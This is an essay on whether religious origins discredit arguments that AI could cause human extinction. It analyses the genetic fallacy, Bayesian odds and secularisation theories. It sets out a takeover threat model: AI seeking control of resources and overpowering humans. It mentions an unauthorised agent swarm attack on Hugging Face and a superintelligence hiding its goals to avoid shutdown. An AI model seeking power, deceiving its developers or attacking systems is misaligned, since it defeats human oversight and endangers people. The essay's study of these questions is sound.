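# Whether the cultural origins of AI extinction arguments count against their truth

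## The charge that fear of AI extinction is a form of religion

The extinction argument is the reasoning that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause the death of all humans. Some people who build AI systems accept it, while others in the field reject it. One common reply is that the fear repeats old religious stories about the end of the world, so nobody need take it seriously. Rejecting or discounting the argument for this reason is an origin-based dismissal. Defenders usually answer that the source of an idea does not settle whether it is true. People on both sides tend not to state what the argument is or what its origin would show about it.

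### The dispute in autumn 2026

The debate intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. In a post reprinted in Aleteia's *Should we be afraid of AI destroying us in the next decade?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". In July, a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the AI development platform Hugging Face without authorisation. After Coxon's warning, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea, according to Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*.

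Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, gave the best-known reply when he called the fear "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult" on Fox News in mid-September (Townhall, 2026). He was criticizing effective altruism, a movement that began in the 2000s to make charitable giving more cost-effective and now has many AI researchers among its followers. Sankar said its members had been prophesying the end of humanity "since before AI was a thing" and that their prophecies had "no rooting in a technical reality". President Trump dismissed the same fears as a "hoax", according to *'Attempted Coup'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

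The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the charge before Sankar did. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the AI-risk movement a cult and placed it in a long Western tradition of millenarian apocalypse cults. He also complained that its members offer no testable hypothesis. That is a criticism of their method, and whether it is right does not depend on the movement's origins.

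Sankar claims both that nothing technical supports the extinction argument and that its believers hold it as cult members hold a prophecy. The second claim might explain why clever people accept a baseless argument, but only after someone has shown that it is baseless, and in the passages Townhall quotes, Sankar asserts this without arguing for it. His point that the prediction is older than the technology is also weaker than it sounds, because such a prediction may be a fantasy that people later applied to real machines, or it may be a good forecast. The Economist, in an editorial that also ran as Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, credited effective altruists with repeatedly predicting AI's rapid progress and found that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios from their blogs of years ago. None of those incidents came anywhere near causing extinction,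 so the record supports the early steps of the argument far better than the last one. The editorial called the charge of cultishness "too crude", while granting that the movement reaches some odd conclusions.

Critics could dismiss Sankar's view by its origin just as easily, since Palantir sells AI software and a slowdown could cost it money. Gavin Merrifield, the general secretary of the British group Christians in Science, raised a similar suspicion about the other side. He told Evangelicals Now that he was "a little cynical" about AI companies that become cautious just as their share prices look shaky. Either suspicion may be correct, but neither bears directly on what an advanced AI system would do.

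### Singler and Croft

A more careful version of the exchange took place on 24 September 2026 at the Religion Media Centre, a British organisation that briefs journalists on religion. *Artificial Intelligence and the Human Future* (Bowring, 2026) introduced the event with warnings that AI could kill off humanity within the decade "through viruses or collapsing infrastructure". The main speakers were Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, and Steven Croft, the former Bishop of Oxford.

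Singler stressed the religious pattern, and The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) gives the fullest account of her comparison. In the Rapture, a teaching popular in American Christianity, God lifts chosen believers to himself at the end of the world. In the technological singularity, a hoped-for moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, people escape the limits of the body by uploading their minds to computers or merging with AI. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, takes God's role. She argued that talk of destruction fits the pattern too, because people often expect a new order to rise once AI has dismantled the present one. She wanted to know why people keep describing the future of AI as either salvation or annihilation. On her account, prophecies of doom have always also been criticism of how people behave at the time, and warnings about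 AI can be too.

Croft replied that the dangers are real whatever language people use to describe them. He had worked on AI in the House of Lords, and he complained that politicians had failed for a decade to take warnings seriously while AI spread through warfare, health care and education faster than public debate could follow. He said nobody should dismiss the dangers as science fiction.

Singler and Croft disagreed less than the format suggests. According to The Korea Daily, Singler asked how people choose to explain the risks of AI and left open how large those risks are, so Sankar could not cite her in support of his conclusion. Croft argued for a broader claim that is easier to defend than the extinction argument. His examples were weapons, hospitals, schools and human relationships, and a reader could accept all of them and still find human extinction far-fetched.

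The pattern also appears on both sides of the policy debate. Peacock (2026), in *Religion news 25 September 2026*, summed up the briefing with a headline that linked resistance to the acceleration of AI with "religious ideas of the apocalypse", which sounds close to Sankar's view. Yet Singler had also discussed investors such as Peter Thiel and a mindset that treats any attempt to regulate AI as an obstruction to progress. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, makes the charge against AI enthusiasts, and treats Elon Musk's prediction that money will not matter in 2036 as a preacher's vision of an ideal future, not an economic forecast. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects humans to merge with machines, eventually agreed that AI is his religion when a reporter for The Independent's *AI Apocalypse?* asked him. In the same article, Geoffrey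 Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google and began to warn about AI, calls the technology "godlike". If religious overtones refuted a forecast, they would refute hopeful forecasts as well as frightening ones.

Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* describes the popular versions of effective altruism and two related schools of thought as a mix of absurd ideas. Its author admits that the number of AI pessimists from that world gives him pause, but he refuses to conclude from the movement's absurdity that "AI is fine".

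### The argument in five premises

To judge whether an origin counts against an argument, one needs the argument. An opinion piece on a Greek news site, Skai's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Artificial Intelligence"), sets out the reasoning that its author attributes to many leading researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AI systems may soon surpass humanity in cognitive power, and there is no obvious reason why they should then go on serving human interests. If their goals diverge even slightly from human ones, the widening gap in ability could become a threat to human existence, and people might go the way of the Neanderthals. Engineers also worry about "power-seeking", the indiscriminate pursuit of influence and resources. Separated and numbered, with the steps that the Neanderthal comparison leaves implicit written out, the argument is this:

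1. Developers will build AI systems far more capable than humans.
2. Developers cannot reliably set the goals of such systems, so a system could end up with goals that conflict with human interests.
3. A system with such goals has reason to seek control over resources and over its own operation, because control helps with almost any goal.
4. Such a system could succeed in taking control, even against human resistance.
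5. If it succeeded, humans would die as a result, whether the system intended their deaths or merely used up what they need to live.

Therefore advanced AI could cause the death of all humans.

None of the five premises refers to religion. A critic can reject the conclusion by denying a premise, as several of the Christian scientists who spoke to Evangelicals Now did. David Watts, a biophysicist, objected to premises 4 and 5 by pointing out that machines run on electricity, while humanity survived for millennia without it. He added that rival superintelligent factions would probably fight one another. John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought extinction "overblown" but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, so he mainly doubts the later premises. Amodei's own warning, in the essay that called for a slowdown, also stops short of premise 5 in one respect,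 because his example is a swarm of agents that takes over the internet and causes a financial catastrophe. Watts also made an origin-based remark, similar to Sankar's but with the accusation reversed, when he called the inevitability of superintelligence a myth "based upon a materialist worldview".

Each premise builds on the ones before it, so doubts accumulate. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. Lowering premise 4 alone to 10% reduces that to about 4%. These figures are only illustrative and cover just one route to extinction, but they show how much a good objection to a single premise can lower the probability without mentioning religion.

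### Valid, sound and true

Philosophers judge whether an argument like this is valid and whether it is sound. It is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. Suppose a shopper reasons that every shop in town closes on Sunday, that the bakery is a shop in town, and that the bakery therefore closes on Sunday. This argument is valid. If the town's chemist opens on Sunday, the first premise is false and the argument is unsound, but the bakery may still be closed. Showing that an argument is unsound therefore removes a reason to believe its conclusion without proving the conclusion false.

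The extinction argument is nearly valid. It also needs the assumption that a very capable system would act on a reason to seek control, and a critic may fairly ask for a defence of that assumption. Most of the dispute, though, is about soundness, that is, whether the premises are true. Defenders accuse Sankar and Andreessen of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim true or false solely by where it came from. They argue that a premise can be true whoever thought of it first. It is harder to say how much the word "solely" matters in that definition.

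### The religious terms

Eschatology is a religion's teaching about the final events of history. In the Christian version that Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zeka 'kıyamet' senaryolarına dahil edildi* outlines, the Antichrist, an enemy of God, seizes power before Jesus defeats him in battle. This imagery comes mainly from the Book of Revelation, which many Christians read as metaphor and others read as prophecy. The same Turkish report cites a 2022 Pew Research Center survey in which about 40% of American adults, and 47% of Christians, believed they were living in the end times. Many Americans therefore already have such a story in mind when they hear warnings about AI.

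Millenarian belief is narrower: it holds that the present order will soon end and a perfect one will replace it. Andreessen used this word in his essay, and it fits some AI forecasts well. An essay from the Social Science Research Council finds upheaval followed by paradise in the predictions of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and compares this sequence with Jewish and Christian texts. The word fits the five premises less well, because they end with everyone dead and no new world afterwards, although Singler may be right that talk of AI doom often includes one.

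### Odds and the likelihood ratio

A claim's origin could still be evidence about whether it is true, without proving anything. The effect of evidence can be calculated using odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 20% probability, for example, is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives the updated odds.

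Suppose a customer thinks there is a 20% chance that a parcel will arrive today. At noon, the courier's website still lists no van on its way. The customer knows from experience that this happens on 30% of the days when a parcel arrives and 90% of the days when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 90, or one third, so the odds of arrival fall from 1:4 to 1:12, a probability of about 8%. If the website were equally likely to list no van on both kinds of day, the ratio would be 1 and the customer would have no reason to change the estimate.

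In the dispute about AI, the evidence is that the extinction argument resembles, or descends from, a religious story. If people would describe a real danger of this size in the language of apocalypse just as readily as an imaginary one, the ratio is 1 and the resemblance is not evidence either way. Sankar needs the ratio to be well below 1, which means the religious pattern must be much more common among false alarms than among true ones.

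### The questions to answer

Judging the exchange fairly requires answering six questions. They are in this order because the answer to an early question can make a later one unnecessary.

1. What is the religious origin supposed to prove: that the extinction argument is false, that its believers lack good grounds, or only that a listener should trust them less?
2. Does the fear in fact descend from Abrahamic teaching about the end of the world, or does it merely resemble it?
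3. If it does descend from that teaching, would such an origin take away the believers' justification?
4. What does the long record of failed doomsday predictions imply about this one?
5. Which of the critics' complaints concern method or evidence, and so survive even if the origin is irrelevant?
6. After all of this, how far should one's confidence in the extinction argument move, and in which direction?

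## Working out what the origin is supposed to prove

Suppose a dinner guest says that the fear of AI killing everyone is just the Book of Revelation with computers. One listener may conclude that AI will not kill everyone. Others may conclude that the argument for the danger is bad, that people who believe it have no good grounds, or that those people deserve less attention. The guest has claimed only that the fear comes from religious belief about the end of the world. None of the four conclusions follows from that claim without a further premise, which each listener has silently added.

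### Four conclusions from one remark

The boldest conclusion is that the claim is false.

1. The claim that AI could kill everyone comes from religious belief about the end of the world.
2. (Unstated) Every claim that comes from such belief is false.
3. Therefore AI could not kill everyone.

The argument is valid only if we add the unstated premise that all such claims are false, and it is then unsound because that premise is false. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus's teaching about the end includes a prediction of wars, famines and earthquakes, and all three have happened many times since. The guest could instead say that most such claims are false, which would make the conclusion probable instead of certain, but someone would have to count the cases to show this.

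A listener might instead conclude that the argument is bad, whatever the truth about AI.

1. People devised the extinction argument under the influence of religious belief about the end of the world.
2. (Unstated) Every argument that people devise under that influence has a false premise or an invalid step.
3. Therefore the extinction argument has a false premise or an invalid step.

This addition also makes the argument valid, but there is little reason to accept the addition, since good ideas can have strange origins. The chemist August Kekulé said that he discovered the ring structure of benzene in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* points out that the dream is no evidence for or against the ring. Chemists had to test the idea. The guest would do better to pick one of the five premises and claim that only the religious story supports it. If that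 were right, the extinction argument as it stands would give nobody a reason to accept its conclusion. But the guest would have to examine the premises to show this.

The remark may also be about the believers.

1. Believers accept the extinction argument only because of religious stories that they have absorbed.
2. (Unstated) Nobody is justified in holding a belief that rests only on a story with no connection to whether the belief is true.
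3. Therefore the believers are not justified.

Sigmund Freud argued in this way against religion itself. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) recounts how Freud traced the belief that good is finally rewarded and evil punished to people's need to make their helplessness bearable, and concluded that nobody is justified in holding it. The unstated premise is fairly easy to accept here, although philosophers disagree about how to formulate it. The stated premise is now much harder to establish, because the critic must show that the religious story keeps today's believers convinced, not just that the idea has religious origins. An engineer who grew up with Revelation may have changed her mind about AI after reading a technical paper. Even if the believers are unjustified, they could still be right by luck.

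The mildest conclusion concerns the listener.

1. Religious stories shape what advocates of the extinction argument say about AI.
2. (Unstated) A listener should give less weight to people's word when something other than evidence has shaped it.
3. Therefore a listener should give less weight to the advocates' word.

Here the unstated premise is close to common sense. The conclusion is also modest, since it is only that we should trust certain people less, and how much less is a separate question.

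A weaker conclusion can rest on a premise that is easier to believe. This lets a critic use a remark about the arguments' cultural origins in two ways. When challenged, the critic can defend it as a reason for caution about the advocates, and the rest of the time let an audience take it as a refutation.

### How the fallacy got its name

People have long been tempted to refute a belief by explaining how others came to hold it. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, finds this temptation in the early Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who observed that people imagine gods with human clothes, voices and bodies, and that horses would paint gods like horses. As Srinivasan notes, the gods could still resemble humans, so the observation doesn't show that the Greeks were wrong, even though it feels damaging to their religion.

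The American psychologist and philosopher William James answered a medical version of the argument from origins. Some writers of his day explained a saint's visions by epilepsy or a disordered gut, and thought this settled what the visions were worth. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), James replied that every state of mind has bodily causes, including the sceptic's, so having such a cause cannot show that a belief is false. He understood that these explanations alarm people because they fear that an account of where their beliefs came from will "simultaneously explain away their significance", a line the philosopher of science Maarten Boudry quotes in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Friedrich Nietzsche had welcomed that effect, writing that belief in God "falls away" once people understand how it arose.

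James's reply about bodily causes also applies to cultural ones, because everyone's ideas about the future came from some culture. A cause that is equally common among true and false beliefs has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence for or against a belief.

In 1926 the philosopher Mortimer Adler reviewed Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy* for The Nation and complained of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation", meaning the substitution of psychology for logic. Srinivasan credits the term "genetic fallacy" to a logic textbook that Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel published in 1934. They described two mistakes. One is to assume that whatever is logically simplest must have come first in time, as in speculative histories of how "primitive" man must have invented language or government. The other is to suppose that the history of a science, art or institution can "take the place of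 a logical analysis of its structure". The dispute about AI concerns this second mistake. Cohen and Nagel objected only to using history as a substitute for analysis, which is narrower than the term's later use. Someone who analyses the five premises and also asks where they came from has not committed the fallacy. The usual definition also allows this, because it includes the word "solely".

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach distinguished more sharply between the context of discovery, meaning how somebody came to think of a theory, and the context of justification, meaning how the facts support it. A physicist may find a theorem by indefensible reasoning and then publish it with a proper proof. According to Srinivasan, Reichenbach seems to have had a pressing motive for the distinction. The Nazis were condemning theories of "Jewish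 origin", including his own, and he wrote the book in Istanbul, where he had fled in 1933 after losing his post in Berlin. She adds drily that if he was right, his motive has no philosophical interest.

In a 1941 essay, the novelist and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis named this error "Bulverism" after Ezekiel Bulver, a character he invented. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father make a correct point about triangles and his mother answer, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he would never need to refute anybody, because he could assume that his opponent was wrong and explain how he had become so silly.

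Lewis's own examples came from Freudians and Marxists. In the summary by FEE, an American free-market foundation, the Freudian attributes admiration for Elizabeth I to a "mother-complex", and the Marxist attributes support for economic freedom to the supporter's class. Lewis accepted that beliefs have causes. In a passage that a reader quotes under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), he treats a reason as a special kind of cause and accuses Bulverists of granting reasons only to themselves. He also saw that both sides of any dispute can dismiss each other's beliefs this way, until nobody trusts reasoning at all.

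His remedy was to check whether a belief is false before asking why someone holds it. If a man thinks he has a large bank balance and a friend suspects wishful thinking, the friend has to check the sums, because examining the man's psychology won't tell him what the balance is. If the sums turn out wrong, the friend may then ask what caused the man's mistake.

Checking the sums is good advice when they are available, as they are with a bank statement. The extinction argument is harder to check because several of its premises are forecasts about machines that do not exist yet. When a listener cannot check a premise directly, the source of the belief may be among the few things left to examine.

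### When an origin is good evidence

Boudry thinks the idea of a genetic fallacy is misleading for this reason. If you have a proof that there is no largest prime number, it doesn't matter whether you learned it while drunk or from a teacher who was a Nazi. But most beliefs come without a proof, and then you can learn a lot from their history. People at a Ouija board feel a cup move towards letters and spell out words, and some of them conclude that a spirit is moving it. Psychologists have found that the participants push the cup themselves, with tiny muscle movements, without realizing it. Spirits might still exist, but the evidence for this one was the moving cup, which now has an ordinary explanation.

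Boudry goes too far when he says that origins are irrelevant only if the independent justification is "rock-solid". A man who expects rain because his knee aches may then see dark clouds. The clouds don't prove that it will rain, but they are as much evidence of rain as they would be if his knee had not ached.

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, examines more precisely when a belief's origin bears on its truth. If somebody with good eyesight sees a cat on a mat at close range in daylight, it is reasonable to infer that the cat is there, because beliefs formed this way are nearly always true. Inferring that a belief is false from its origin requires a process that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement calls such a process "anti-reliable" and thinks examples are rare. Wishful thinking does not qualify, and neither does a magic eight-ball,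 a toy that gives random answers, since it gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. Learning that a belief came from an eight-ball removes a reason to hold it without providing evidence that it is false.

Suppose a listener gave human extinction by AI a 2% chance before hearing from any expert and a 10% chance afterwards. If he then learns that the experts' fear has no connection with the facts, he should go back to 2%, assuming he has learned nothing else in the meantime, but he has no reason to go lower. To justify a lower estimate, a critic has to show that fears with this origin are wrong more often than other claims of the same kind.

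One of Klement's few anti-reliable sources is the astrologer who makes very detailed predictions about a person's life. Such a prediction will usually fail because so many details must all come true. A forecast that AI will kill everyone by a certain year has some of this weakness, wherever the forecaster got the idea. The conclusion of the extinction argument is only that AI could kill everyone, with no year specified, so it has much less of this weakness.

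Klement also describes a common kind of argument that starts from the fact that someone holds a belief. He imagines being sure that the 2004 Olympics will take place in Athens without remembering how he knows. The best explanation of his confidence is that he read it somewhere reliable, so it is probably true. People reason about AI in the same way.

1. Many of the people who build AI fear that it could kill everyone.
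2. The best explanation of their fear is that they have seen evidence of the danger.
3. Therefore the danger is probably real.

Anyone alarmed by Jacob Coxon's report of what the builders of AI believe was probably reasoning this way. The dinner guest's remark is then a proper reply, because it offers a different explanation of the builders' fear. Klement makes the same point about Christianity. If someone argues that only a real Jesus could explain why so many communities have believed in him, a critic may suggest wishful thinking or pressure to conform without committing a fallacy. The critic of AI fears still has to show that religious stories explain them better than evidence does. If the critic succeeded, the builders' fear would no longer support the conclusion, but the five premises would be as strong or as weak as before.

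This also means that defenders cannot rule out talk of origins altogether. Anyone who supports a warning by citing the speaker's Nobel prize or years inside an AI company is arguing from the warning's origin. Klement notes that some textbooks call only attacks on a belief's origin fallacious, although their explanation of the fallacy applies equally to praise of its origin.

Ward begins with a claim whose origin looks about as bad as possible. Andy, who has paranoid schizophrenia, claims that someone is closely monitoring all his daily activities. A critic answers that the claim is a symptom of his illness and therefore false. This argument is invalid. Adding the premise that every claim with this cause is false would make it valid, but nobody should accept that premise. Andy's illness may even make his claim more likely to be true, since people who care about him have a reason to monitor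 him.

Ward still finds a use for this sort of criticism, which he calls a genealogical critique. Critics should direct it at the premises someone would offer for a claim, and conclude only that one of them is false or still needs support. Ward's example is medical research funded by a drug company. Because money sometimes influences what researchers publish, the funding gives readers a reason to examine the methods more closely, though it does not make a favourable result wrong. If the result survives, the suspicion has led to a useful check. If it does not, some other group may still have a sound argument for the same conclusion, so critics have to proceed case by case.

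A critic of the extinction argument could follow this advice by looking for the premise most likely to have come from a religious story. Premise 5, that everyone dies once AI takes control, is a good candidate. A person used to stories in which the whole world ends at once might assume that losing control to AI means everyone dies, without noticing that this step needs a defence. The critic can fairly ask what would kill the last few million people, and an advocate can answer by describing a mechanism. Premise 3, that control over resources helps with almost any goal, is much less open to this suspicion because it has no obvious counterpart in Revelation.

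### Testimony and argument

All these cases depend on whether the listener is relying on testimony or on an argument. Relying on testimony means believing something because a certain person says it, whereas an argument has premises you can assess for yourself. A simple test is to imagine finding out that the speaker was joking. If you would then lose your reason for the belief, you were relying on testimony.

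The test explains one of Boudry's examples. A friend claims that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions. You are right to stop taking the claim seriously, because his word was your only evidence. If he had opened the phone and shown you a transmitter, his state of mind would hardly matter.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that AI could kill everyone, accepts that a belief's origins can matter. *The Genetic Fallacy* (Yudkowsky 2008) gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People who cannot work through all the possible continuations of a game trust the computer's move because they understand the program that produced it. Trusting an expert is similar. According to a summary in a repost for the series *Rerunning the Sequences*, Yudkowsky also held that a belief's original justification may be only part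 of the evidence for it today, but that people easily go on believing untruths from a source they have since rejected. For example, an engineer who left her church years ago might still hold its belief that history is about to end.

Most listeners rely on both testimony and argument when they think about AI. Anyone can consider whether resources and control are useful for most goals, so premise 3 requires little trust. But most people depend heavily on researchers to tell them how capable future systems will be and how reliably developers can set those systems' goals. A machine-learning specialist who has studied the experiments depends less on what other researchers say. The remark about Revelation may therefore be relevant to a worried parent who has read only headlines but almost irrelevant to the specialist.

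Checking every premise does not entirely remove the need for trust. A commenter on Boudry's article imagines a question on which a clever person could build an equally strong case for either side, but everyone who builds one is biased toward the same side. Strong arguments for that side would then be weak evidence that it is right, because nobody has written down the opposing ones. Someone persuaded by the five premises should therefore also look for the best objections, preferably from people with a different background.

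### Sankar's remark, read four ways

Shyam Sankar's attack on effective altruism can serve as a test case. He called the movement a doomsday cult whose prophecies were older than AI and had "no rooting in a technical reality".

If Sankar meant that AI could not kill everyone, the word "cult" does not establish this, because cult members can believe true things. His argument would have to rest entirely on the phrase about technical reality. If that phrase is correct, the danger has no technical support, whether or not the people who fear it resemble a cult.

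Sankar may have meant that the extinction argument is bad. On that reading, the same phrase matters most, and it is a criticism of content that a defender has to answer. But it is too general to assess until he says which of the five premises lacks technical support. A defender could then try to produce the evidence.

His remark is strongest as a claim that the believers are unjustified. If they were predicting the end of humanity before AI existed, they cannot have got the idea by observing AI systems, so the timing is relevant evidence about its origin. But they could have got the idea from premise 3, which a person can assess without observing any AI system, and they may hold it now because of what AI systems have done since. Geoffrey Hinton began his warnings after years of work on the technology at Google, so the point about timing does not apply to him.

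Finally, Sankar may have been advising viewers to trust effective altruists less. This is reasonable advice for a viewer whose worry rested entirely on their word, if the comparison with a cult is accurate. But Sankar gave little reason to think it is, and he plainly wanted viewers to go further and stop believing in the danger. Lewis would have called this Bulverism, because Sankar had not first shown that the belief was baseless.

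### The reverse error

Showing that Sankar commits the genetic fallacy does not show that the extinction argument is correct. A defender who concludes that it does also makes an error, which logicians call the argument from fallacy.

1. Sankar's argument against the danger from AI is fallacious.
2. Therefore the danger from AI is real.

The form is easier to judge in a trivial case. Alice argues that all cats are animals and Ginger is an animal, so Ginger is a cat. Bob notices that her logic is bad and concludes that Ginger is not a cat. His conclusion is as unsupported as hers, and someone would have to look at Ginger to find out who is right.

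The defender's argument needs the premise that any claim attacked with a fallacy is true. That premise is false, because critics have used the same fallacy against opposite claims. They have dismissed both the hopeful and the fearful forecasts about AI as religion, and the two cannot both be true. When a defender exposes the fallacy, the listener's confidence should return to what it was before Sankar spoke.

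The accusation of fallacy can also be mistaken. The philosopher William Lycan has pointed out that people sometimes call a view fallacious without showing any error in the reasoning behind it. Beth Singler, for instance, did not infer from the religious pattern that the danger is unreal, so a defender has no such inference to correct. The accusation also fails against a critic who is answering an appeal to authority. If a defender says that everyone should be frightened because the experts are, the critic is entitled to ask what frightened the experts.

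## Checking whether the fear comes from Abrahamic end-times belief

Two things can resemble each other without sharing an origin. The English word "much" and the Spanish word "mucho" look alike and mean nearly the same thing, but they come from different ancient words. Something with a religious origin may also have lost its religious meaning. "Goodbye" is a worn-down form of "God be with ye", but an atheist can say it without meaning it as a prayer.

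Someone who says that the fear of AI extinction comes from Jewish, Christian or Islamic teaching about the end of the world may mean that the fear resembles that teaching, descends from it historically, or is influenced by it today. To show resemblance, a critic has to compare the two sets of ideas and check that ordinary warnings don't resemble the religious stories just as closely. To show descent, a critic has to identify people who took the idea from religious sources and passed it on, and check that the dates fit. To show present influence, a critic needs data on individuals showing that those with more exposure to the stories fear AI more than otherwise similar people with less exposure.

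### Resemblance

Many later writers build on *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), in which a scholar of religion compares early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world with popular science books about robotics and AI. In the religious writing, believers felt alienated in the world as it was, longed for a new and heavenly one, and expected to receive purified bodies so that they could live there. Geraci found the same three elements in the popular science books. Their writers were frustrated by the limits of the body and looked forward to a virtual world, which people would enter by copying their minds into machines. The copies would think better than we do and, because they could multiply without limit, would never die.

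Abrahamic end-times belief closely matches a hope about AI, not the fear of extinction. None of the extinction argument's five premises involves alienation, the promise of a new world or new bodies. A critic who cites this comparison against the argument is citing a study of a different belief, even if some people hold both.

Two years later, Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* went further, claiming that pervasive Judaeo-Christian beliefs about the apocalypse had produced the beliefs that people will upload their minds and that computers will soon become "transcendently intelligent". The belief about computers is close to premise 1, that developers will build AI systems far more capable than humans. If Geraci is right, religion helped make that premise popular among both enthusiasts and worriers. But premise 1 is also the easiest premise to compare with something outside religion,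 namely what AI systems can already do.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) lists six stages that he finds in most millenarian stories and matches each to something in the discussion of AI. We can test how much this match proves by applying the same stages to a warning that turned out to be correct. In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on land from ultraviolet light. The table shows Thelot's matches for AI beside matches for ozone.

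| Stage | AI, according to Thelot | The ozone layer |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | Human bodies and minds are flawed | Industry releases CFCs into the air |
| Prophecy | AI will free people from their bodies | Chemists warn that CFCs destroy ozone |
| Tribulation | People lose their jobs and society is in upheaval | A hole in the layer opens over Antarctica |
| Existential risk | A superintelligence without human values could end humanity | Stronger ultraviolet light could harm life across the planet |
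| Intervention | A researcher works out how to give AI the right goals | Governments agree to phase out CFCs |
| Utopia | An age of abundance, life on other planets and digital immortality | The layer recovers |

The warning about ozone depletion fits five stages easily and the sixth with some stretching, although it came from atmospheric chemistry. Thelot's own description of the stages includes an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second, and our knowledge of asteroids comes from astronomy, not religion. Even a dentist's advice fits. The patient has neglected his teeth, the dentist predicts trouble, the toothache begins, the tooth is in danger, the dentist intervenes, and the patient can look forward to healthy teeth. Because nearly any warning about a serious but avoidable danger has this shape, finding it in warnings about AI is not evidence that they came from religion.

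Thelot also has to change the pattern to make AI fit. The prophecy in his general list is a warning of a cataclysm, but in the AI version it is a promise that technology will free people from their bodies. Enthusiasts make that promise, while pessimists warn of the existential risk, so the six stages combine the beliefs of two groups that disagree. Some people do believe the whole sequence. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that AI will exterminate humanity by default, but that it would create a permanent utopia if researchers aligned its goals exactly with human ones. That outlook can reasonably be called millenarian, but someone who doesn't believe in the utopia can still accept all five premises.

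More specific parallels would be better evidence. Thelot points out that the Antichrist wins people's trust by deceit, and that in the AI story a superintelligence pretends to share human values while it pursues its own goals. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan offers a subtler example. He says that some late medieval theologians, including Muslim thinkers of the Ashʿarite school and Franciscans such as William of Ockham, objected that their colleagues had made God too predictable, and insisted that God could have acted quite differently. This left them with an alarming God, who could do anything to matter or minds and was not restrained by any human standard. They then distinguished what God could do from what God, in his goodness, actually does. Moynihan compares this to the distinction between unaligned and aligned superintelligence.

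These parallels are harder to find in everyday settings, but both can be explained without borrowing. If developers would switch off a system that revealed its goals, the system has a reason to hide them, just as the Greeks had a reason to hide inside the wooden horse. And anyone who thinks about an agent of nearly unlimited power, whether God or a machine, will soon ask what restrains it, so theologians may simply have worked on the problem first.

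### Descent

The best evidence that an idea about AI came from religion would be a feature that religion explains but AI itself does not. Similarly, a teacher who suspects copying looks for identical mistakes, because two pupils can reach the same right answer separately.

The debate about how much secular thought owes to religion is older than the debate about AI. In 1949, the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress is secularised eschatology. Christians had taught that history moves towards salvation, and on his account modern people still believed that history was heading somewhere better, but without God. Moynihan explains that this was a serious charge because modern thinkers claimed to have broken with religious dogma and to rely on their own reasoning. That claim would be hard to defend if they had taken their central idea from the religion they rejected.

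Another German philosopher, Hans Blumenberg, replied in 1964 that the idea of progress was not taken from Christianity. In his account, the apocalypse kept failing to arrive, and over the Middle Ages people gradually came to think of history as something they made themselves. They saw discoveries and inventions accumulate, which gave them their own reason to believe in progress. Christianity had also taught them to expect an answer to a much larger question, what the whole of history is for. When its answer stopped convincing them, they turned to the idea of progress for a new one, although it was never suited to that question.

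Suppose a bakery moves into a former post office. The baker's recipes don't come from the postal service, but customers keep coming in for stamps, so the baker eventually starts selling them. Löwith would say that the bakery is the post office under a new name. Blumenberg would say that it is a new business that has taken over an old role, and that the former post office explains only why it sells stamps.

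If Löwith's account is right for AI, the fear of extinction is the Last Judgement with a machine in God's place. If Blumenberg's is right, religion left people with a question about how human history ends, and the extinction argument is a new answer with its own reasons. In that case, religion would help explain why people find the subject gripping and why they exaggerate it, but not where the five premises came from.

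Moynihan sides with Blumenberg and applies his account to AI. He thinks the idea of a threat to humanity's whole future is "treacherously well-shaped" for filling the gap that religious promises left. His main example is the expectation that an AI with the right goals would bring history to a final, perfect state, which people should then make permanent and spread through the universe. Christianity promised such a state for centuries, and nothing about computers suggests that history has one, so the expectation looks like a mistake carried over from religion. Moynihan suspects that he overreached in the same way at the end of his 2020 book. But the mistake is again in the hopes about AI, and he says plainly that none of this makes the dangers unreal.

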